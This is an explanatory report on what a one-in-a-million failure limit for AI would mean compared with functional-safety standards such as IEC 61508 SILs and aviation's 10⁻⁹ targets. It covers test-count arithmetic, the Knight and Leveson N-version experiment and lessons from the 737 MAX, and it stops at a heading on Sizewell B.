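# Reliability thresholds for high-risk AI: what a one-in-a-million failure standard would require, and how it compares with functional-safety practice

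## What a failure rate is, and what one in a million would mean

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. Examples include a light curtain that stops a press when an operator reaches into it and a circuit that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. A thick wall around the reactor also makes the plant safer, but engineers class it as a passive measure because it does not have to detect anything or act. Engineers in the process, rail, machinery and nuclear industries have long worked to numerical limits on how often active systems may fail dangerously.

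Artificial intelligence is now used, or is a candidate, for jobs such as detecting people near a robot, obstacles on a railway line, and signs of disease in a photograph of an eye. AI law contains no numerical failure limit, and one failure in a million is an obvious figure to propose. That limit could be strict or uselessly weak, depending on whether it applies per decision or per hour of operation. A camera system that makes ten decisions a second makes a million in about 28 hours, while a single machine running continuously would take about 114 years to reach a million hours.

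### Safety functions and how they fail

The general standard in this field is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998, and the 2010 edition is still current. The standard grew out of a dispute about using computers for safety. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) recounts that plants before the 1980s ran their safety logic on electromechanical relays, which engineers found fairly easy to understand and verify. When programmable controllers arrived, many safety professionals doubted that they should be used for this work, because a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. Lundteigen has related doubts about AI today, because nobody can review a trained model the way they would review ordinary code.

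A safety function is a specific action that prevents harm. In a washing machine, the hazard is the spinning drum, and a safety function might be keeping the door locked until the drum stops. A demand is an occasion on which the function has to act, such as when someone pulls at the door mid-cycle.

Safety functions fail in two ways. A random hardware failure comes from wear or physical damage. Nobody can predict when a given valve will stick, but the owner of a thousand valves can count how many stick each year and get a usable rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or (for a machine-learning system) training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. A backup copy of a program doesn't protect against a bug, because both copies fail on the same input, whereas identical valves stick at different times.

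This difference matters for any numerical limit because reliability calculations were developed for hardware. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), a draft of part 5 of the next edition of IEC 61508, treats the rate of random hardware failure as something engineers can estimate with reasonable accuracy, but concedes that, in general, nobody can quantify the probability of systematic failure. It therefore allows a manufacturer who meets all the standard's requirements for a safety function to claim that the function achieves its numerical target. For software, this claim rests on evidence about how people specified, wrote and checked it. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that IEC 61508 has no explicit numerical reliability requirement for software. The numerical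 targets apply to whole safety functions, which always include some hardware.

Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and its faults are present from the first day. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, gave the usual explanation in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The program is fixed, but its surroundings supply inputs in an unpredictable order, and occasionally one is an input that the program gets wrong, so errors appear to arrive at random. The same reasoning applies to a trained neural network. Because the failure rate depends on both the program and its surroundings, it can change when the program is moved to a place with different inputs, even if the code stays the same.

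### The bands in IEC 61508

The standard uses two measures of failure, depending on how often the safety function has to act. A function in low-demand mode, such as the emergency shutdown of a well-run plant, faces less than one demand a year on average. Its measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when a demand arrives. A function in high-demand mode faces one demand a year or more, and one in continuous mode works all the time as part of normal operation. The measure for both is the average rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

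IEC 61508 divides each measure into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs). The values below come from the 2010 edition, as reproduced in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022).

| Level | PFD (dangerous failures per demand) | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
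| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one. In an example from Lundteigen, a function with a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³, which is inside the SIL 2 band, fails once in 200 demands. If a demand comes once a year, the accident the function is meant to prevent happens about once in 200 years. The factor of 200 is 1 divided by the PFD, and engineers call it the risk reduction factor.

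The draft of the next edition keeps the table's lower limit on the target that anyone may set for a single safety system, at 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. It states that a simple device might do better, but treats these figures as the limit of what relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can achieve at present. Lundteigen reports that when a risk analysis produces a target below 10⁻⁵ per demand, engineers assume it is unrealistic and go back to the design. Some industries will not use even SIL 4, but railway signalling relies on it heavily because a railway has few other systems to help reduce the risk.

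Besides setting numerical limits, a SIL determines how much redundancy the hardware needs, which programming practices the developers may use and how much checking they must do. Lundteigen explains that PFD and PFH leave out some kinds of failure, and that the data and models behind them are uncertain, so engineers want a second set of requirements that does not depend on the calculation. A SIL applies to a whole safety function rather than to a component. A "SIL 3 controller" is one that can support safety functions up to SIL 3, if the sensors, valves and everything else in the chain are good enough too.

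Fowler adds a warning that is quite relevant to AI. A low failure rate shows that a safety function does what its designers specified, but not that the specified action is enough to make the hazard tolerable. A function that never fails may still leave considerable risk. The function can also create a new danger by acting when it should not, for example by braking a train in response to a shadow.

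### Where the figure of one in a million comes from

One in a million has a history outside engineering as a level of acceptable risk. *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, Rodricks's 2019 memoir, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dealt with cancer-causing substances in food before the mid-1970s. The agency had set its limit for aflatoxin, a mould poison found in peanuts, at the smallest amount chemists could detect. When their instruments improved, the limit fell, whatever the danger to health. Rodricks, then a scientist at the agency, thought this made no sense.

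In 1961 Nathan Mantel and William Bryan, of the National Cancer Institute, had proposed an alternative, which was to extrapolate from animal experiments down to the dose at which the added lifetime risk of cancer would be 1 in 100 million. They called that dose "virtually safe". In the 1970s Peter Hutt, the FDA's general counsel, took up the idea for residues of animal drugs in meat, with a more cautious method of extrapolation and a looser target of a lifetime risk below 1 in a million. Rodricks acknowledges that this number was a policy choice, not a scientific one. Under the current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the FDA still uses the figure, assuming that a residue causes no significant increase in human cancer risk if it corresponds to a maximum lifetime risk of 1 in a million in the test animals.

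Other agencies borrowed the one-in-a-million figure. Two reviewers, Kelly and Cardon, phoned officials at federal and state agencies that used it and found none who knew where it came from, according to a summary published by NMFRC, a resource centre for the metal-finishing industry. They traced it to the FDA and judged it arbitrary. The figure is not universal even in the United States. According to *Occupational Exposure to Formaldehyde and Cancer Risk Assessment in an Anatomy Laboratory*, the Environmental Protection Agency tries to keep risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, with one in a million at the strict end.

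*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses an individual risk of death of 1 in a million *per year* as the guideline below which a risk is "broadly acceptable". A higher risk may still be tolerable if its benefits justify it and the people responsible keep it as low as is reasonably practicable, up to limits of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. HSE compared its guideline with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and said that nobody should treat the figures as rigid benchmarks. In the late 1990s, for example, the annual risk of death from domestic gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, already below the guideline, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks because the deaths caused public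 concern out of proportion to the average risk.

A lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million, spread over 70 years, comes to about 1 in 70 million a year, far below an annual risk of death of 1 in a million. Both are risks to a person, while an engineer needs a limit on the failures of a machine. That limit depends on a chain of estimates, so a tolerable risk of 1 in a million a year does not translate directly into a failure rate of 1 in a million. Suppose that a process runs out of control once in ten years, and that one time in ten a worker is standing where the result would be fatal. Without protection, that worker's risk of death is 1 in 100 a year. To reduce it to 1 in a million, the safety function needs a PFD of 10⁻⁴, on the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. But the target for individual risk covers every danger the worker meets, and the IEC draft suggests giving each safety function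 only a percentage of it. If this function is given a tenth of the target, its PFD has to be 10⁻⁵, the strictest value the standard accepts.

### One in a million per demand, per hour and per decision

Read as a probability of failure on demand, 10⁻⁶ is ten times stricter than the strict end of SIL 4, and no single system can claim it under IEC 61508. Two separate systems might reach it together. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, and they fail independently, both will fail on the same demand only once in a million. They are not independent if a common-cause failure can disable both, as when both sets of designers made the same mistake.

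One in a million is a modest standard if it is a rate per hour. It sits on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, the two least demanding levels, and amounts to one dangerous failure in 114 years of continuous running. A manufacturer with 10,000 units in the field at that rate should expect a dangerous failure about every four days.

Developers of machine-learning systems usually measure something else again, the share of outputs that are wrong. This is the per-decision failure rate: the chance that one output, such as the verdict on one image, is wrong in a way that matters. To compare it with the table one has to know how many decisions the system makes. Let *p* be the per-decision failure rate, *K* the number of decisions per hour and *t* the time in hours. The chance that a single decision is right is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *Kt* decisions are right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself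 *Kt* times. For small *p* this is very nearly exp(−*Kpt*), and the probability of at least one failure is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−*Kpt*).

Butler and Finelli derive this formula for flight software, assuming that *p* is constant. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If its per-decision failure rate is 10⁻⁶, *Kp* is 0.036 failures an hour, or one every 28 hours. The chance of at least one failure is 3.5% in the first hour and 58% in the first day. The weakest limit in the table, the top of the SIL 1 band, is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. If every wrong decision is dangerous, the system's failure rate is 3,600 times that limit.

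Slower systems come out better, and the spread is enormous:

| Decisions made | Failures per hour at 10⁻⁶ per decision | Average time between failures | Place in the PFH table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a second | 0.036 | 28 hours | 3,600 times the SIL 1 limit |
| One a second | 0.0036 | 12 days | 360 times the SIL 1 limit |
| One a minute | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 years | 6 times the SIL 1 limit |
| One an hour | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | boundary of SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
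| One a day | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2,700 years | SIL 3 |

Rearranging the formula gives the per-decision failure rate, *p* = −ln(1 − P)/(*Kt*). To meet the SIL 1 limit, the system that makes ten decisions a second would need a per-decision failure rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one wrong decision in 3.6 billion.

Not every wrong decision is dangerous. A detector can miss a person only when one is in the image. If people appear in one image in a thousand, and *p* is the miss rate for those images, then *K* should count only them, which makes 36 an hour. The failure rate falls to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, still over the SIL 1 limit but by a factor of less than four. A designer may also argue that a single missed frame does no harm, because the camera takes another a tenth of a second later. That is often true but hard to quantify, because misses in successive frames are not independent. A miss is a systematic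 failure, and the same person in the same odd posture and bad light will probably still be there in the next frame. The rate of two misses in a row therefore can't be found by squaring *p*, which would give one in a million million pairs of frames.

### How many tests it would take

The simplest way to show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a million decisions is a failure-free test, in which the tester runs *n* tests and accepts the system only if it passes all of them. A system whose true failure rate is *p* passes them all with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or very nearly exp(−*np*). The tester wants a system right at the limit to have little chance of being accepted, say 5%. Setting exp(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, or about 3.0, and setting it equal to 0.01 gives ln 100, or about 4.6. The number of tests needed is therefore about 3/*p* for 95% confidence and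 4.6/*p* for 99%. For a limit of 10⁻⁶, that is about 3.0 million or 4.6 million tests without a failure.

The confidence level describes the procedure. A 95% procedure gives a bound that holds at least 95 times in 100. Ladkin describes this more loosely as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the system has the property in question. Ladkin concludes that if a safety requirement says the software *shall* have some property, a statistical test cannot by itself show that the requirement holds, because some doubt always remains.

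Passing is harder than it looks, even for a good system. One with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁷, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million tests. A tester who sees a failure need not give up, because the binomial formula, which gives the chance of any number of failures in *n* tests, also gives a bound when the count is one or two. The price is a longer test:

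| Failures observed | Tests for 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence | Tests for 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| One | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
| Two | 6.3 million | 8.4 million |

These figures hold only if the tester sets the plan beforehand and nobody changes the program. Someone who plans 3.0 million tests and continues to 4.7 million only because a failure turned up has a 7.6% chance, not 5%, of accepting a system exactly at the limit. If the developers correct the fault behind the failure, as any responsible developer would want to, they have a new program and the count restarts from zero.

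The same calculation applies to hours of operation. Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence takes three million failure-free hours, which is 342 years for one unit running continuously or about four months for a fleet of 1,000. At 99% confidence, one unit would take 525 years. Ladkin gives the corresponding figures for every SIL. Showing that a function meets the upper limit of the SIL 4 band at 95% confidence takes 30,000 failure-free demands, which a test laboratory might manage. For a function in continuous operation, it takes 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years on one unit. Butler and Finelli concluded that such testing is infeasible for the stricter limits in aviation.

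A limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per decision is easier to demonstrate than 10⁻⁶ per hour because it is a much weaker limit for a system that makes many decisions an hour. At ten decisions a second, the three million decisions needed to show the per-decision limit take three and a half days. Showing the per-hour limit for the same system would take 108 billion decisions.

### The conditions behind the bound

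The arithmetic above is sound, and the main question is whether it applies. Ladkin wrote on the subject after an inquiry from industry about an annex to IEC 61508 that gives statistical guidance for software with a record of past use. Ladkin thinks the annex is not enough for a non-expert to apply the method successfully. Three million successes support the formula's conclusion only if several conditions hold.

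The trials have to be independent. Ladkin considers a client who wants to use an existing operating system in a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without failure, well over the 30 million hours that the formula requires. The formula assumes that the chance of failure in the next instant is always the same, whatever has happened so far, but an operating system's chance of failure changes as it runs. It almost never fails just after it starts up, because otherwise nobody could use it, but it is certain to fail once it is a few microseconds from an inevitable crash. The mathematics still works if each whole run, from start-up to shutdown, counts as a single trial. But the input to each trial is then the full sequence of events during the run, including their timing, and hardly any such sequence will ever occur twice. Ladkin concludes that it is nearly infeasible to establish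 an operating system's reliability this way, and notes that the annex specifically recommends the method for operating systems.

Software that returns to a fixed starting state after each use is a much better candidate for treating each use as an independent trial. Some reactor protection systems work this way. They process a short series of readings, act or do not act, and then reset. A neural network that processes each image separately and keeps no memory also starts from the same state every time. But the frames of a video are still not independent trials. Three million frames at ten a second make 83 hours of video, and if that video shows 200 different encounters with people, a test of how often the network misses people has closer to 200 trials than to three million.

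The failure rate also has to be constant. A new software version, a retrained model, or a camera lens that slowly gets dirty breaks this condition. Butler and Finelli observe that if the rate changes over time, a tester would have to estimate it separately for each stage of the system's life, which takes even more testing.

The tests also have to match the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs the system receives in real use and how often each occurs. Ladkin gives the example of a program with a maintenance mode. A certain combination of input values, which the supplier knows about but the customer may not, switches the program into a state that lets a technician inspect its internal data but stops it from doing its critical job. The supplier's operating records contain no such episodes. A customer then installs the program where the inputs match those records, except that the special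 combination occasionally occurs, and the program fails each time. If the combination makes up one input in 10,000, the failure rate is at least 10⁻⁴, a hundred times worse than the 10⁻⁶ that three million failure-free tests appeared to establish.

A gap in an image classifier's test data has the same effect as a built-in maintenance mode would. A detector that always misses people in wheelchairs can pass any number of tests if none appear in the test set.

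The profile includes surroundings that nobody thought of as inputs. Ladkin describes assessors who were checking whether a moderately critical program depended on its environment. The developer assured them that the program did not use satellite positioning signals and that this was deliberate. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Finally, the tester has to detect every failure, including failures masked by another fault. For a reactor trip this is fairly simple, because the specification determines the correct response to a given set of readings. For an image classifier, someone has to know the right answer for each of the three million images. If human labellers supply the answers and make one mistake in a thousand, the test set contains about 3,000 wrong labels. When the model makes the same mistake as the labeller, the test counts the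 failure as a success.

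## Aircraft flight control: one failure in a billion flight hours

A flight-control computer turns commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces many times a second throughout the flight, so its failure rate is measured per flight hour. For failures that could destroy the aircraft, the limit is one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹), which is a thousand times stricter than one in a million per hour and equal to the lower end of the SIL 4 band. Nobody has found a way to demonstrate a rate this low for complex software, and regulators do not require such a demonstration.

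### How severity sets the allowed rate

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks manufacturers to identify an aircraft's failure conditions, meaning the dangerous or troublesome states that one or more failures could produce. The worse the effects, the rarer the condition has to be. The classes below come from the FAA's guidance for large passenger aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

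| Class | Typical effects | Allowed average probability per flight hour | How often that means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less | Perhaps once or more in the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | Several times across a number of aircraft |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 10⁻⁷ or less | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type |
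| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | Never in the life of all aircraft of the type |

The limits are approximate, and in the two worst classes the FAA will generally accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit. But no single failure may cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how improbable it is, so a catastrophic condition normally takes at least two failures, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. In one of the FAA's examples, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed. The part it backs up may then fail once in a million flight hours, because the product is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A common cause of both failures would invalidate the multiplication, so the FAA expects a separate analysis to look for one.

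The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. It concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Checking every hazard against that total would have been onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them. The limit for a single failure condition was therefore one in a billion per flight hour, a thousand times lower than the one-in-a-million accident rate for the whole aircraft.

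John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, gives another derivation in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011). He considers a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten catastrophic failure conditions, and none of these is to occur in the life of the fleet, each condition can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby notes that manufacturers now build some aircraft types in the thousands and airlines fly them for more hours.

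The limit is less reassuring for larger fleets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Such a fleet flies roughly 100 million hours in that time. If its aircraft had 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be ten. The FAA says the values are not accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because aircraft designed to them have been acceptably safe in service.

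### Why testing cannot reach the target

Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. At ten inputs a second, the program handles 360,000 inputs during the flight. By the conversion formula given earlier, it may fail on no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ of them, or about one in 360 trillion. A program at this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester with one unit would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 units the wait would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten units. At the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, these waits are one-tenth as long but still impractical.

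Programmers normally test until something fails, repair the fault and test again, and the gaps between failures get longer. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to those gaps to estimate the failure rate of the latest version, so the count does not have to restart from zero after each repair. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such models often predict well when the required reliability is modest.

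Repeatedly testing and repairing a program is not a practical way to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because the last faults take too long to appear. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair divides the rate by about four, and the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only once in about 100 trillion inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years at ten tests a second. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates rest on the generous assumption that the curve stays accurate at such low failure rates.

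Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, a possibility most growth models ignore. Testing can rule this out only with another long run without failures.

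Slow systems are an exception if testers can run them quickly, since they can meet the same target with a higher failure rate per input. Butler and Finelli calculated the average time to see one failure if each test takes a tenth of a second, for a limit of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission:

| Inputs in real use | Average test time to one failure |
|---|---|
| Ten a second | 1.14 million years |
| One a minute | 1,900 years |
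| One an hour | 32 years |
| One a day | 1.3 years |
| One a month | 16 days |

They thought the lower rows were optimistic, because slow systems usually need more computing time per input and someone also has to check the answers. Flight control belongs in the top row in any case.

Testers can try every possible input to a very small program. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test set-up at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, including checking the answers. At that speed, a 32-core computer could, within a day, test every input to a program that takes three yes-or-no flags and three 8-bit numbers, which are enough to describe three grey pixels of an image.

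### What other evidence adds

Littlewood and Strigini asked how far other evidence could make up for what testing cannot show about a program's reliability. They treat reliability as a degree of belief, which an observer updates as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. This observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of surviving another billion. Someone who gives it an even chance of surviving a million hours after testing it for only 1,000 must have believed it was nearly that reliable before the test began.

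A good development method might justify such a belief. If all *n* earlier projects using the method met their targets, and the observer again started with no opinion, the chance that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next program still has a 1-in-12 chance of missing its target. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the resemblance. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which can be wrong. Combining all this evidence with a long test raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

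They accept that extremely reliable software exists. Telephone exchanges in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But it is difficult to justify a claim of such reliability before a system has been in service for years.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Engineers use redundancy to build very reliable hardware from ordinary parts, and software engineers tried to do the same. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × 10⁻¹². If the program runs once a second, the probability of such a failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence,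 the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

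The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 inputs with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

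Many of the shared failures came from similar misunderstandings. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so contact between classmates is an unlikely explanation.

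Software versions written by separate teams can fail together even if nothing connects the teams, because some inputs are harder than others. Littlewood and Strigini make this argument in general terms. Suppose, as an invented example, that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each version then has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per input. Multiplying the rates of two versions gives 10⁻⁸, but both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is 10⁻⁵ of all inputs and a thousand times more.

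Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students fiercely criticized the experiment. They objected to the use of student programmers, the "casual" development process, the short acceptance test and the small size of the programming problem. They also claimed that their own later study had found different results, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

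Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study counted identical faults, but different faults can also make versions fail on the same input, which defeats a voter. They found no evidence that the study had tested independence. The UCLA study, too, had used students, and its 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ. The acceptance test was meant only to screen programs that the students had already tested themselves.

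A repeat of the experiment carries more weight than either side's arguments. A NASA-led group tested 20 versions of a program, written at four universities, on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). The repeat was not a wholly separate check, because Knight was a co-author, but so was John Kelly, one of the critics.

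Separate versions still help. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three versions combined by a vote failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for an average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one in a million. Engineers can also use a second version to detect trouble, without claiming that failure probabilities multiply. Knight and Leveson describe the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run side by side and the system disconnects if they disagree. This is acceptable because the crew can land safely without the system.

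More experiments could not justify multiplying the versions' failure rates together at the level of reliability aviation needs. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would predict a shared failure about once in 10 billion hours. If shared failures actually occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show none, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. Cost used to be another obstacle, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. Cheaper versions are not necessarily more independent, and several written by the same model could well contain the same mistakes.

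### Rules for software without a failure rate

Since no test can establish a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, aviation regulators oversee how developers produce and check the software. The usual guideline is DO-178C, from 2012. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. They include planning, reviews, testing and tracing each requirement through to the code. People independent of the developers must satisfy 33 of the objectives at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C.

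Rapita prints 10⁻⁹ beside level A and 10⁻⁷ beside level B. These numbers are limits for the failure conditions that the software could contribute to, not failure rates for the software itself. Level A has two more objectives than level B, and the number of objectives that need independent people is twelve higher, but nobody has shown that this extra work makes failures a hundred times rarer.

Rushby calls this a conundrum because the objectives all concern correctness, while the limits concern frequency. One proposed solution is to estimate the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. More checking could reasonably raise that probability. The chance of failure on a demand is then the chance that the software is imperfect multiplied by the chance that it fails on a demand if it is imperfect. If those chances are 1 in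 100 and 1 in 1,000, the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000 per demand. The first figure is still an expert judgement rather than a measurement, but the method makes that judgement explicit.

According to Ashmore, analysts commonly leave software out of their calculations for the whole aircraft or give it an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which can direct effort to the wrong place. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third part has no backup. Reading the figures in Ashmore's example as probabilities per flight, the mechanical part has a failure probability of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. If the program is assigned 10⁻³¹, only the third part seems worth improving. But if the program's failure probability is also 10⁻², the pair fails together with a probability of 10⁻⁴, assuming independence, and contributes ten times as much risk as the third part.

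### The Boeing 737 MAX

The safety record of certified aircraft software is very good. Rushby wrote in 2011 that "no crash in passenger service has been ascribed to software error", although there had been lesser accidents and incidents. Rushby attributes this partly to DO-178B, the previous version of the guideline, and partly to an industry that investigates every accident, has long experience and changes its designs slowly. But the record is limited as statistical evidence. By the rule for failure-free tests, 100 million flight hours without a software-caused crash would only support an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per flight hour at 95% confidence, which is thirty times the target of one in a billion.

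Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. On each flight, a single sensor wrongly indicated that this angle was too steep, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) traces the crashes to the requirements rather than the code. The people who assessed the design had not addressed how likely a single-sensor fault was or what hazards it posed. The paper calls this an egregious case of a general pattern, in which accidents to modern aircraft come from mistakes about what a system should do, and none from a failure to check that the software meets its specification.

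The claim that certified software has never caused a crash is therefore true only if "software error" means a mismatch between a program and its specification. MCAS was software, and its commands drove two aircraft into dives. It was not perfect by Rushby's own definition, because perfection depends on what the requirements should have been. Fowler's warning about functions that reliably do the wrong thing also applies. A failure probability for the MCAS code, however low and well supported, would not have revealed the danger, but a correct hazard assessment should have, because the FAA does not allow a single failure to lead to a catastrophe.

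Hazard assessments also depend on assumptions about pilots. The FAA considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the analyst may assume in the calculation that the pilots will certainly correct the problem. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in 2020, after the crashes. Following that law, the FAA's 2024 guidance emphasises that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

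### What this implies for AI assurance

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for decades, compare this history with current efforts to show that AI is safe. In traditional engineering, developers describe the system's surroundings, analyse the hazards and check that the safety requirements deal with them. They then write a specification and verify that the finished system meets it. Aviation does the verification well, using fairly elementary methods such as code review and testing, and its accidents come from errors in the earlier steps.

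Machine learning also makes verification difficult, because trained models are very hard to review. Developers of general-purpose models cannot properly analyse the hazards either, because they do not know where customers will use the models. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) give very low confidence by the standards of critical systems, and that trying harder with everyday methods will not raise it enough.

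They recommend building the safety case around the whole system instead of the model alone. A second, differently built model can help, but for the reasons Knight and Leveson found, they expect it to improve safety more than confidence in an estimated failure rate. They have more hope for a guard, a simple and thoroughly checked component that monitors the complicated one and intervenes when it leaves safe limits. In a nuclear reactor, a guard needs only a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow. A guard works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it, which is less likely when the task is to detect a person in an image.

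## Sizewell B: testing the software that shuts down a reactor

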